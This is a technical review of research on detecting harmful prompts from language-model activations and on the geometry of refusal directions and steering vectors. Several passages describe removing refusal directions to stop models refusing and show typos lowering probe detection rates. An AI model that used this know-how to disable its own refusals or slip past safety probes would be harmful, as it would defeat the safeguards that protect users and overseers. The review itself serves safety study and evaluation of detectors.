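
The score equals (θ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²) plus a constant, so it ranks prompts by how far their angle is from the safe average in either direction. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, for example, safe prompts had an average angle of 67.5° with a standard deviation of 15.3°. Harmful prompts averaged 103.2°, 2.3 standard deviations higher.

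The safe prompts came from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, and the 520 harmful ones came from AdvBench, a standard test set. A third set, XSTest, supplied 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Llorente-Saguer tested six small models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen3.5-0.8B, and a version of each whose refusal behaviour other developers had removed.

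The AUROC for separating harmful prompts from ordinary ones was between 0.937 and 0.964. For separating them from the harmless prompts in XSTest, which sound dangerous, it was 1.000 in all six models, so every harmful prompt scored above every one of those harmless prompts.

A much simpler baseline, which flagged prompts with low cosine similarity to the average safe activation, performed almost as well as LatentBiopsy. It was worse by 0.008 to 0.050 in four models and better by 0.009 and 0.004 in the other two. Using more principal components as references made the detector worse by 0.033 to 0.063.

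The choice of layer is a weak point. Llorente-Saguer picked the layer with the highest AUROC on the same prompts that produced the reported scores, so harmful examples were used to set up the detector. This choice can't have created the result, because AUROC varied by less than 0.08 across the 24 layers and never fell below 0.88. But a user with no harmful examples couldn't find the best layer.

### The sign of the axis

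Harmful prompts had larger angles than safe ones in the Qwen3.5 models and smaller angles in the Qwen2.5 models. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* treats this as a real difference between the two families and calls its cause an open question.

The angles for the Qwen2.5 models may differ from the others only because of the sign chosen for the principal component c. That sign is arbitrary, and reversing it changes every angle θ to 180° − θ. The table shows the average angles as reported and with the axis reversed for the Qwen2.5 models only.

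| Model | Safe, as reported | Harmful, as reported | Safe, after reversal | Harmful, after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, base | 66.5° | 103.8° | 66.5° | 103.8° |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, instruction-tuned | 67.5° | 103.2° | 67.5° | 103.2° |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, refusal removed | 67.3° | 103.2° | 67.3° | 103.2° |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base | 104.2° | 77.8° | 75.8° | 102.2° |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruction-tuned | 101.1° | 75.4° | 78.9° | 104.6° |
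| Qwen2.5-0.5B, refusal removed | 109.1° | 74.5° | 70.9° | 105.5° |

After the reversal, harmful prompts average between 102° and 106° in all six models, and the two families look alike. The paper gives no rule for choosing the sign, though its released code might contain one. Some software uses a rule such as making the largest coordinate positive, but that is unrelated to harm and could easily give opposite signs in two model families. A better rule is to choose the sign that puts the average safe angle below 90°. Under that rule, harmful prompts had the larger angle every time.

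The sign affects only the claim that the families differ. It doesn't change the detector's AUROC, because reversing the axis moves μ₀ along with every other angle.

### Why the harmful cluster looks so tight

The angles of harmful prompts had a standard deviation of 1.7° to 3.0°, compared with 10.5° to 15.6° for safe prompts. Llorente-Saguer suspected that AdvBench's prompts share a narrow template, which would give them similar activations at the last token.

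Part of the contrast comes from the method. The reference line is the one along which safe prompts vary most, so their angles are bound to be widely spread, and there is no reason for another group to vary as much along it. In an appendix, Llorente-Saguer computed the line from harmful prompts instead. The harmful prompts then had the more widely spread angles, so much so that new harmful prompts tended to lie farther from the harmful average than safe prompts did.

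A narrow range of angles also doesn't mean that the activations are close together. All points on the globe at 13° south are 103° from the North Pole, but they can be on opposite sides of the planet. In 1,024 dimensions, vectors at the same angle to a fixed direction can differ in far more ways. Even for uniformly random vectors, that angle has a standard deviation of only about 1.8°, the same as for the harmful prompts in Qwen3.5. Random vectors would average 90° rather than 103°, so the harmful prompts do have something in common, but the narrow spread is weak evidence for it. Their average pairwise cosine would be a better measure of how alike they are.

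### The full stop at the end

In the April paper, Llorente-Saguer reported that every harmful prompt from AdvBench ended in a full stop, compared with 0.1% of Alpaca prompts and none in XSTest. A rule that flagged prompts for a final full stop alone would separate AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC above 0.99.

LatentBiopsy is especially vulnerable to this flaw because it uses only the last token's activation. That token was a full stop in the harmful prompts and a word in nearly all the harmless ones. This difference could explain the high AUROC, the tight cluster of harmful prompts and the perfect score against XSTest.

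In the Qwen3.5 models, AUROC against XSTest was 1.000 at every layer, including the first. After one layer, the activation at the last token contains little information about the rest of the prompt and still mostly reflects the token itself. This result therefore also suggests that the 770 prompts were separated by whether they ended in a full stop or a word, rather than by their intent.

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, measured how much a change in punctuation can rotate an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing a final question mark with a full stop rotated the activation at that token by 24.7°, and replacing it with a slash rotated it by 59.9°. At the next token, which marks the end of the user's message, the rotations were 7.9° and 26.4°. Two different prompts typically differed by 34.6° there. In their typo experiments, the activation's norm hardly changed, so scaling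 activations to unit length would not have removed the disturbance.

These rotations are large enough to matter for LatentBiopsy. The average harmful and safe angles were 26° to 37° apart in the six Qwen models. Swapping one punctuation mark for another would not be enough to produce that gap, because a 25° rotation changes the angle to a fixed line by at most 25°, and usually by less. Replacing punctuation with a word could rotate the activation more. In three models, including one Qwen model, David and colleagues found that a typo in a word rotated the activation at that token by 43° to 56° on average.

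### The untrained score without punctuation

For the April paper, Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation from every prompt and expanded the tests to 12 models, adding Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B in the same three versions. Llorente-Saguer also added two more collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. The untrained score was now the angle between a prompt's activation and the average safe activation. Its AUROC averaged 0.606 and never exceeded 0.770, and its TPR at 1% FPR was below 2% in every model.

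It would be wrong to put the whole drop down to punctuation, because several other things changed:

- The March detector used the last token's activation. The April one used max pooling, which takes each coordinate's largest value over all the tokens in a prompt.
- The reference changed from the first principal component to the average safe activation, and the score no longer flagged deviations in both directions.
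- The harmless test prompts now included XSTest along with Alpaca.
- Separate validation prompts determined the layer, and they did so by the performance of a different detector.

The new test sets can't account for the drop, because the untrained score also did poorly on AdvBench against Alpaca alone, the pairing used in March. Its AUROC there was 0.50 to 0.64 overall and 0.55 to 0.64 in the six Qwen models, where the March detector had scored at least 0.937. In those six models, the AUROC for AdvBench against XSTest fell less, from 1.000 to between 0.81 and 0.97. To isolate the effect of punctuation, a researcher would have to run the March detector unchanged on the same prompts with and without their full stops.

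### What a random direction scores

In the April tests, a random direction beat the untrained angle score in seven of the 12 models. For each model, Llorente-Saguer drew one random unit vector and scored prompts by projecting their activations onto it. The random directions' AUROC averaged 0.641 and ranged from 0.542 to 0.741.

The paper reports an "effective" AUROC, which reverses the score whenever the plain AUROC is below 0.5. With 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts, this reversal would raise the average AUROC of an uninformative score from 0.5 to only about 0.51. The random directions must therefore have captured real differences between the two sets of prompts.

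Prompt length may explain this. Under max pooling, every extra token can raise a coordinate and none can lower it, so longer prompts have larger coordinates. The projection onto almost any direction will therefore rise or fall somewhat with length. Whatever the cause, 0.5 is too low a baseline for an untrained direction in this setting. A fairer baseline would be the distribution of scores from a few hundred random directions, which take almost no time to compute once the activations are available.

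### Training on harmful examples

Llorente-Saguer also trained three detectors on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, and chose the layer using another 50 of each. This avoided the March paper's problem with layer selection.

The simplest detector projects activations onto the difference-in-means direction. A second starts from that direction w and adjusts it to increase a smooth version of AUROC:

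average of S(wᵀ(x − y) / τ) over all pairs of a harmful activation x and a harmless activation y

AUROC gives each pair 1 if the harmful prompt scores higher and 0 if it doesn't. Because this value jumps between 0 and 1, it can't be used to work out which way to adjust w. The function S replaces the jump with a smooth rise, and τ, set to 1, controls how gradual the rise is. The third detector is trained the same way, but its score is the angle between an activation and w. Only the ranking matters, so this detector is a linear probe on activations scaled to length 1, as shown earlier for cosine similarity.

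The table gives averages over the 12 models.

| Detector | Harmful examples in training? | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, adjusted for AUROC | Yes | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Projection, difference in means | Yes | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Angle, adjusted for AUROC | Yes | 0.962 | 60.7% |
| Projection onto first principal component | No | 0.665 | 1.1% |
| Projection onto a random direction | No | 0.641 | 3.2% |
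| Angle from the average safe activation | No | 0.606 | 0.3% |
| Perplexity (how unexpected the text is to the model) | No | 0.587 | 0.2% |

The trained detectors also did well on data from other sources. The best projection had an average AUROC of 0.961 for separating HarmBench from Alpaca, and 0.962 for separating JailbreakBench from Alpaca. Neither set contributed to training. None of the prompts had final punctuation, so the detectors don't depend on full stops. The difference-in-means detector also had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in larger Qwen3.5 models, up to 9 billion parameters.

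These harmful prompts have a distinctive direction, but finding it took labelled examples. The difference-in-means direction was on average 82° from the first principal component of the safe prompts, so the main way safe prompts differ from each other is a poor guide to how harmful prompts differ from safe ones.

The angle detector matched the best projection to within 0.003 in four of the 12 models. Its average was lower mostly because of the instruction-tuned and refusal-removed versions of Qwen3.5, where its AUROC was 0.915 and 0.902.

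### Where angle beat projection

In the middle layers of Qwen2.5, the trained angle detector did much better than either projection. For all three versions, the projections' AUROC was about 0.97 in the first two layers, fell below 0.80 across layers 2–20, and recovered to 0.96 in the last three layers. The angle detector's AUROC stayed above 0.95 where the projections were weakest.

The angle detector is itself a projection, applied to activations after scaling them to unit length, so the gap must come from something about the lengths or the training. This conflicts with Llorente-Saguer's suggestion that these layers may store information in a distributed form that a projection can't recover. Llorente-Saguer also suggests that harm may have a second "geometric mode" in these layers.

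Massive activations, which persist through a model's middle layers, are a plausible cause. Under max pooling, a massive activation at a single token is enough to appear in the pooled vector. Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 for one prompt and 1,200 for another, while the remaining coordinates have a combined length of 20. In a projection, that difference of 200 could outweigh all the other differences. After scaling to unit length, the large coordinate is 0.9998 for the first prompt and 0.9999 for the second, so it hardly affects the comparison.

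Training could also contribute. If raw projections differ by hundreds while τ stays at 1, the sigmoid is almost flat for most pairs and provides little gradient for adjusting w. The angle detector doesn't have this problem because two angles can never differ by more than 3.14 radians. Training the projection detector on unit activations would test both explanations. If its AUROC rose to 0.95 in the middle layers, a second geometric mode would be unnecessary.

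### Two angles of 73°

The trained angle direction was on average 73.4° from the difference-in-means direction. Llorente-Saguer takes this as a sign that the two detectors use different representations, but the Llama models give reason to doubt that.

In Llama, the trained direction was within 2.8° on average of the average safe direction, where training had started. The starting direction had an AUROC of 0.517 to 0.557, and the trained one reached 0.977 to 0.989, so a tilt of less than 3° provided nearly all the useful information. The rest of the vector probably points along an offset that all prompts share, which barely affects the ranking. If so, the trained direction could be at a large angle to the other detector's direction even if training had tilted it towards that direction. Removing the average safe direction from both vectors before comparing them would give a more informative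 angle.

In a separate comparison in the same paper, Llorente-Saguer found a similar average angle, 72.6°, between harm directions estimated from max-pooled activations and from last-token activations. The comparison used four instruction-tuned models, with prompts in the models' chat format.

In a further experiment, Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token harm direction from the activations and trained a new detector on what was left. The detector's AUROC fell from at least 0.988 to between 0.601 and 0.802 with last-token activations, but didn't fall with max-pooled activations from prompts in chat format. The signal that max pooling recovers is therefore largely separate from the one at the last token, even at the same layer.

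Angles between max-pooled vectors need careful interpretation, though, because max pooling depends on the choice of coordinates. For example, two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) pool to (1, 1), which has length 1.41. Rotating both activations by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which pool to (0.71, 0.71), with length 1. Rotating the whole activation space would therefore change the angles between pooled vectors, even though it need not affect the model's behaviour. Averaging the tokens' activations avoids this problem.

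### Performance with few false alarms

LatentBiopsy's high AUROC may overstate its practical value. Its harmful prompts all have similar angles, so they get similar scores. The AUROC is therefore roughly the share of safe prompts that score below the harmful ones. At an AUROC of 0.95, about 5% of safe prompts score above the harmful ones, so a threshold that only 1% of safe prompts exceed would probably miss most harmful prompts.

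*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* reports precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) of 0.875 to 0.928 at the threshold that catches 90% of harmful prompts. With 520 harmful and 520 safe prompts, that works out to false alarms on 7–13% of safe prompts. The paper doesn't report TPR at 1% FPR.

The April paper reports both AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR, and the two often disagree. For instance, Llorente-Saguer took the difference-in-means direction from the base version of Gemma-3 and applied it to the instruction-tuned version. Compared with using the instruction-tuned version's own direction, this lowered AUROC only from 0.979 to 0.922 but lowered TPR at 1% FPR from 75% to 17.5%.

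TPR at 1% FPR is much harder to estimate than AUROC. With 750 harmless test prompts, a 1% false alarm rate allows seven or eight false alarms, so a few unusual prompts determine the threshold. For the best projection on the refusal-removed version of Qwen2.5, the 95% confidence interval was 0.975 to 0.986 for AUROC and 45.5% to 84.0% for TPR at that rate.

The choice of harmless prompts also affects the results. The revised version of the April paper tested separate safety classifiers on the same prompts. At a 1% false alarm rate, ShieldGemma caught 80–95% of harmful prompts when the harmless ones came from Alpaca, but only 15–31% when they came from XSTest. WildGuard caught at least 97.5% in every combination, compared with 80% for the best projection. These classifiers took 50–90 milliseconds per prompt, whereas the projection adds about 4 milliseconds when the model is already running.

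Small changes to prompts can also lower a probe's detection rate at strict thresholds more than they lower its AUROC. David and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations at the end of the user's message in Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts from 29 datasets. They then added ordinary typos to the test prompts, about three characters per message. AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.993, but TPR at 1% FPR fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Adding a short fixed text after the user's message and taking the activation there reduced the drop in TPR from 12 percentage points to 0.6, because the effect of a typo fades within about ten tokens.

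Unfamiliar data lowered the probes' performance more than typos did. David and colleagues tested five types of probe on datasets left out of training, and AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.92 before they added any typos.

### Models that no longer refuse

Both of Llorente-Saguer's papers found that detection worked about as well in models whose refusal behaviour other developers had removed. LatentBiopsy's AUROC was 0.952 in the refusal-removed version of Qwen3.5 and 0.950 in the instruction-tuned version. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 0.937 and 0.942. In the April tests, the best projection's AUROC varied by at most 0.014 between the three versions of any model. Base models, which have not been trained to refuse, did about as well as the others.

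Llorente-Saguer concludes that models learn to recognise harmful intent as part of understanding language, and that safety training mainly changes how they respond to it. Experiments that intervene on activations support this distinction between recognising harmful intent and responding to it. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction, and cases where a model refuses an instruction it represents as harmless.

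Persistence alone is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it may seem. A detector that responded only to words such as "bomb" or "hack" would work equally well in all three versions, because removing refusal doesn't change the words in a prompt. LatentBiopsy would also work equally well in all three if it were responding to full stops.

Results from the early layers suggest that much of the separation comes from vocabulary. In the April tests, the best projection already had an AUROC above 0.92 at the first layer in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen3.5 models. Tokens have exchanged little information by then, so max pooling over them roughly summarizes which words the prompt contains. However, a detector of alarming words alone should struggle with XSTest, and the best projection separated harmful prompts from XSTest prompts with an average AUROC of at least 0.975. XSTest may also differ from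 the harmful sets in phrasing, which could make the two easier to separate.

### Wording or intent?

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes respond to wording. They showed that a simple classifier based on short word sequences, with no access to a language model, was over 95% accurate on most pairings of harmful and harmless datasets. They then trained probes on last-token activations and had GPT-4o make the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, for example by changing a request about making a bomb into one about making bread.

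Probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca were at least 99% accurate on the original harmful prompts. They were only 21–26% accurate on the harmless rewrites, flagging about three-quarters as malicious. When GPT-4o also rephrased the rewrites, accuracy rose to 83–100%. The probes had evidently learned AdvBench's phrasing.

Full stops might explain part of this, since a rewrite with the same structure would normally keep its final punctuation. But they can't explain all of it, because probes trained on HarmBench, whose prompts have no final punctuation by Llorente-Saguer's count, were only 21–37% accurate on rewrites of those prompts.

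*Intent Laundering* (2026) adds to the suspicion of a shared template. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain many near-duplicates, more at most levels of similarity than an equally large set of school mathematics problems. A random split of AdvBench will therefore put close copies of the training prompts in the test set, so the April paper's average AUROC of 0.992 for AdvBench against Alpaca is probably too high. Its results on HarmBench and JailbreakBench are a better guide.

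Some later datasets are more careful. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) pairs each harmful request with a harmless version, typically made by changing about seven words. A probe can't separate these pairs by punctuation or template, but it could still separate them by the changed words alone.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) instead adds a classification instruction after the prompt and probes the activations that follow. This improved performance on unfamiliar datasets even when the instruction contained no words related to attacks, so such words can't explain the improvement. The paper does not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

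### Replications

No independent replication of LatentBiopsy appears to have been published by early December 2026. Its author named testing on a model family other than Qwen as the most important next step. The closest later work is *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), which uses labelled prompts to learn a harm direction for each layer and tracks the cosine similarity between that direction and the last token's activation.

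In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosines of harmful prompts were near zero in roughly the first eight layers, then rose steadily through the middle layers to about 0.4 or more in the late ones. The cosines of harmless prompts stayed around zero on average. The same pattern appeared in Mistral-7B, OLMo2-7B and Qwen-3-8B, and it persisted when the researchers paraphrased the prompts.

One would expect a gradual rise if the last token has to collect information about harm from the rest of the prompt. LatentBiopsy also used the last token, but it separated AdvBench from ordinary prompts with an AUROC above 0.88 at every layer, including the first. The models and datasets differ, but this contrast is another reason to think that LatentBiopsy mostly detected how the prompts ended.

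## Is refusal one direction, and when do two estimated directions differ?

Refusal in chat models probably depends on more than one direction, but the angle between two estimated directions is weak evidence for this. Two estimates of the same direction can lie 36° apart just because they come from different prompts. Experiments that add or remove a direction are more convincing, although their results also depend heavily on the prompts chosen.

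### Adding up unit differences

Some datasets come in pairs, such as a true and a false answer to the same question. Subtracting one activation from the other gives a difference dᵢ for each pair, and dividing it by its length gives a unit difference uᵢ. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, treat these unit differences as draws from a von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution whose mean direction μ is the concept. As for any vMF sample, the maximum-likelihood estimate of μ is the sample's mean direction:

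μ̂ = (u₁ + … + uₙ) / ‖u₁ + … + uₙ‖

Nguyen and Leng call the method SAND, for Sum of Activation-based Normalized Differences.

A difference-in-means direction adds up the same differences at their full length, so longer differences count for more. SAND is safer if the long differences come from pairs that also differ in some irrelevant way. But if every difference is the same signal plus normally distributed noise of equal spread, the plain average is the maximum-likelihood estimate, and scaling to unit length has no advantage.

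Nguyen and Leng also tried rescaling the space with a matrix Ψ, normalising the differences dᵢ there and mapping the result back. Mapping back undoes Ψ and leaves the sum of dᵢ/‖Ψdᵢ‖, so this version adds the same differences with different weights.

In Llama-2 models, all three methods gave closely aligned directions for truthfulness and for utility, especially from the middle layers on. One explanation is that the differences between paired activations have similar lengths, so SAND and difference-in-means give them nearly equal weights. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured these lengths in 36 datasets and found a single peak with a fairly small spread in each. This explanation is simpler than anisotropy of the activations, which Nguyen and Leng suggest. Anisotropy doesn't explain the alignment by itself, because subtracting paired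 activations cancels any offset they share.

Nguyen and Leng compared SAND's accuracy with that of the first principal component of the differences. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers, SAND raised average accuracy from 60.7% to 62.3% across three Llama-2 chat models, using six example pairs. On five other question sets, the gains ranged from 0.1 to 9 percentage points. When they added each direction to a model's activations, SAND's male-to-female direction made "queen" more likely relative to "king", as intended, while the principal component made it less likely.

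Reversing the component's arbitrary sign would have fixed that failure and a similar one for capital letters, but not the failure in the third test, where the French-to-Spanish component pushed the model towards capital letters. The accuracy tests are evidence that adding up differences works better than principal component analysis. They did not include difference-in-means, so they are not evidence that the vMF model improves on a plain average.

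SAND also needs meaningful pairs, because its direction can change with how the prompts are paired, while the difference-in-means direction does not. Arditi and colleagues' harmful and harmless instructions have no natural pairs, and if they were paired at random, the differences would largely reflect changes of topic.

### How far off is an estimated direction?

Suppose each unit difference has an average cosine of a with the true direction μ. The sum of n differences then has length na along μ. Each difference also has a part at right angles to μ, with a length of about √(1 − a²). If these parts are independent and have no preferred direction, their squared lengths add up, so together they have a length of about √(n(1 − a²)). The angle θ between the estimate and the true direction is therefore given by

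tan θ = √(1 − a²) / (a√n)

With a = 0.2 and 100 pairs, tan θ is 0.49, so the estimated direction is off by about 26°. In 4,096 dimensions, a = 0.2 corresponds to a κ of about 850.

Two estimates from separate sets of pairs each have a component of cos θ along μ. Their errors are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the cosine between the estimates is about cos²θ. In the example, this cosine is 0.81, so two estimates of the same direction are about 36° apart.

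| Average cosine with the true direction (a) | Number of pairs | Error of one estimate | Angle between two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 72° | 85° |
| 0.1 | 100 | 45° | 60° |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 17° | 25° |
| 0.2 | 10 | 57° | 73° |
| 0.2 | 100 | 26° | 36° |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 9° | 12° |
| 0.5 | 10 | 29° | 40° |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10° | 14° |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 3° | 4° |

To use the formula, a researcher can estimate a as the square root of the mean pairwise cosine between the unit differences. A mean pairwise cosine of only 0.04 corresponds to a = 0.2. R̄ would slightly overestimate a because of its noise floor.

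The table assumes that the pairs are independent. If 100 pairs include paraphrases and carry only as much information as 27 independent pairs, the error in the example grows from 26° to 43°, and two estimates lie about 58° apart. The table also assumes isotropic noise, which is spread equally over all directions at right angles to μ. If the noise lies in a few dimensions but still averages to zero, the typical error stays the same, but the angle between two estimates varies more from sample to sample.

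A bias that every pair shares is a worse problem. With AdvBench's full stops, for example, the estimate would mix harm with punctuation, however many pairs there were. Splitting the data in half does not reveal this, because both halves have the same bias.

Overlapping samples can make estimates look more stable than they are. Braun compared steering vectors from 100 pairs with the vector from all 500 and found a cosine above 0.9 for most datasets. Because the 500 pairs included the 100, the cosine would be about 0.45 even if the pairs' differences had no common direction. Under the assumptions above, a cosine of 0.9 means the 100-pair vector is about 29° from the true direction, and two vectors from separate sets of 100 pairs would be about 40° apart.

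The estimated direction can also depend on the method used. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared difference-in-means with logistic regression on the same data. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.94–0.99 for compassion in two models and for honesty in Llama, but 0.80 for honesty in Qwen, which is an angle of 37°. Llorente-Saguer found a larger angle, 73°, between harm directions extracted in two different ways.

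### Correcting an angle for noise

Estimation error usually makes two directions look less alike than they are. If their errors are independent, the expected cosine between the estimates is the true cosine multiplied by each estimate's cosine with its own true direction. Researchers can measure the effect by estimating each direction twice from separate data. If r₁ and r₂ are the cosines between repeated estimates, then

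true cosine ≈ observed cosine / √(r₁r₂)

This is the same correction that psychologists use for correlations between unreliable tests.

Data from Joad and colleagues fit these rules well. In Gemma-2-9B, they computed refusal directions, each from 32 refused harmful prompts and 32 answered harmless ones. These directions had an average cosine of 0.96 (an angle of about 16°) with the direction computed from nearly 20,000 prompts. Under the rule, two directions from small samples should have a cosine of 0.96², or 0.92, with each other, and a separate comparison of repeated estimates gave 0.92.

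Joad and colleagues also computed a direction from harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused, minus harmless prompts that it answered. Repeated estimates of this direction had a cosine of 0.77 with each other and 0.10 with the ordinary refusal direction. Correcting for noise raises 0.10 to 0.12, the same cosine they found by averaging the repeated estimates. Noise therefore explains almost none of the difference between the two directions.

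### Agreement and steering

Researchers add a steering vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested such vectors on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and attitudes. In several sets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. How well steering worked depended mostly on the dataset, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between results for a Llama and a Qwen model.

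In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed a steering vector for each of 36 behaviours by averaging 250 differences, each between the activations for an answer that showed the behaviour and one that didn't. In datasets where the individual differences had a higher average cosine with this vector, steering had larger effects in Llama-2-7B-Chat and pushed fewer answers the wrong way.

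This measure of agreement is essentially R̄, the average cosine between unit vectors and their mean direction, except that Braun and colleagues used the difference-in-means direction, which gives longer differences more weight. They also divided the average length of the differences by the length of their average, which gives the inverse of an R̄ weighted by length. This ratio was around 2 (a weighted R̄ of about 0.5) for the datasets where steering worked best and above 4 (a weighted R̄ below 0.25) for those where it worked worst.

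When agreement is low, the average direction poorly describes the change that each prompt needs. This, rather than estimation error, is probably the main reason steering fails. At a ratio of 4, the formula for tan θ gives an error of only about 14° with 250 pairs, so the average direction is still fairly well known.

Part of the disagreement may come from the question format. Tan and colleagues randomised whether A or B was the answer that showed the behaviour, so each difference also contains the difference between the two letters, added in half of the pairs and subtracted in the other half. These letter components cancel in the average but lower R̄. If the letter component is three times as long as the behaviour component and at right angles to it, each difference has a cosine of only 0.32 with the behaviour's direction.

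High agreement also doesn't guarantee better steering. Braun tried seven prompt formats, some with instructions to show or avoid the behaviour. For most datasets, instructions without a pre-written answer made the differences agree so well that ten pairs gave nearly the same vector as 500, with a cosine above 0.95. Yet no format steered the model clearly better than the others. An instruction that appears in every prompt adds much the same difference to every pair, so it can raise R̄ without making the vector match the behaviour better. Agreement is useful for comparing datasets that share a format, but not for choosing between formats.

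Vectors made from the same questions in different formats had cosines of 0.07 to 0.86 with each other, but they steered about equally well on average. Very different directions can therefore have similar effects on behaviour.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern for refusal. They estimated a direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between categories ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. As a control, they drew repeated samples within each category, and these gave average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99.

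The control is a little too favourable because some categories were small. The hate speech category had at most 50 prompts, so any two samples of 32 shared at least 14 prompts. Sampling error still can't explain most of the differences between categories, but the source of the prompts might explain some. When Joad and colleagues estimated the general refusal direction from two different datasets, the cosine between the estimates was only 0.70, an angle of about 46°. The seven categories related to safety or content policy had cosines of 0.39 to 0.92 with each other, so many of these pairs were no further apart than the two estimates of the general direction.

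An estimated direction also seems to depend on the dataset used to estimate it. The direction for the safety category in the CoCoNot dataset had cosines of 0.55 to 0.72 with the directions for that dataset's four non-safety categories. The direction for the safety category in another dataset, WildGuardMix, had cosines of only 0.13 to 0.31 with those same four directions.

Sharing harmless prompts, by contrast, raises the cosines. Ten of the 11 categories drew their harmless prompts from the same pool, so their refusal directions start at roughly the same point, the harmless average. If that average and the averages of two refusal categories form an equilateral triangle, the two refusal directions have a cosine of 0.5 even if the categories have nothing in common. A cosine of 0.5, which is typical of these data, is therefore not evidence that two kinds of refusal share half of their direction.

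Intervention experiments support the claim that many directions can cause refusal. When Joad and colleagues added each of the 11 directions to the activations of three models, nearly all of the directions made the models refuse most prompts, harmful or not. Joad and colleagues describe the directions as a single control knob. But their main comparison used such high steering strengths that differences between the directions would have been hard to see. At less than a third of that strength, Gemma refused 91–99% of harmful prompts with every direction, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts ranged from 38% for three non-safety directions to 82% for the direction estimated from requests for professional advice.

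The directions also changed how the models refused. In Gemma, the direction estimated from questions that treat the model as a person always led to refusals about the model's limits, such as having no body. The direction from incomplete questions mostly led to replies that the request was unclear. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen.

Joad and colleagues explain the similar effects using features learned by sparse autoencoders. For each category, they ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, and took the top 1,000. Between 878 and 893 features appeared in all 11 lists, depending on the layer. That overlap may be inflated, because a feature that is never active scores zero in every category. If fewer than 1,000 features score above zero, inactive ones could fill the rest of every list.

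### Removing a refusal direction

Removing a direction, unlike adding it, tests whether refusal depends on it. When Joad and colleagues removed one safety direction from Gemma, the model still refused 34–45% of the prompts in the four non-safety categories, but at most 15% in each safety category. It had refused all of these prompts before. This is good evidence that the non-safety refusals also depend on something else. The contrast was weaker in Llama, which still refused 11–49% of prompts in the non-safety categories and 2–43% in the safety categories.

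Their other removal results are harder to interpret because the choice of prompts made a large difference. A direction from 32 WildGuardMix prompts, selected using the dataset's refusal labels, removed 76% of Gemma's refusals. Another direction from the same dataset, with prompts selected according to Gemma's own refusals, removed 2%. So when a single-category direction fails to stop other kinds of refusal, the cause may be how the prompts were selected rather than the category.

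According to the main results, a direction from a mixture of all 11 categories removed 70–87% of refusals. In the appendix, however, directions from simple mixtures removed an average of 35% in Qwen-7B, 38% in Llama and 46% in Gemma. In Qwen, directions from five mixtures that differed only in their random choice of prompts removed between 17% and 64%. The 70–87% figures match the best runs of other methods, which used WildGuardMix prompts alone for Qwen and a mixture restricted to short questions with clear refusals for Llama and Gemma.

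The success of short questions suggests that grammatical form affects the estimate. A refusal direction may partly track imperative phrasing, such as "Write a threatening letter", if commands are more common among the harmful prompts than the harmless ones. Joad and colleagues also found a feature across categories that GPT-4 labelled "Disallowed or multimodal imperatives", based on the 20 prompts that activated it most. Both pieces of evidence are weak, because the recipe also selected for length and clear refusals, and the label is one model's interpretation of a few prompts. A direct test would compare harmful questions with harmless commands. If the harmless commands scored higher along the direction, it would be tracking phrasing more than harm.

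### Harmfulness and refusal

The usual refusal direction mixes refusal with harmfulness, because it compares harmful prompts that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered. Joad and colleagues' data allow refused and answered prompts to be compared with harmfulness held fixed, which gives one direction for harmful prompts and another for harmless ones. If refusal had a single direction, both should point along it. Their average cosine was 0.28, and correcting for noise raises it only to about 0.34, an angle of 70°. However, harmless prompts that a model refuses often sound dangerous, so wording may still account for part of the difference between the two directions.

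In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, adding the harmfulness direction made models classify harmless instructions as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing that classification. This difference in effects is better evidence that the directions are distinct than the angle between them would be, especially because they come from different token positions. The harmfulness direction comes from the end of the user's instruction, and the refusal direction comes from the end of the whole prompt, just before the model replies. Directions estimated at different positions could differ for reasons unrelated to safety.

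Joad and colleagues cite two studies that also distinguish detecting harm from refusing. A 2026 paper by Zhang and Sun splits refusal into one direction for detecting harm and another for carrying out the refusal. A 2025 study by Yeo and colleagues found separate sets of features for harm and refusal.

### Refusal cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, argue that refusal can depend on a whole cone of directions. A cone contains every vector of the form

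w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

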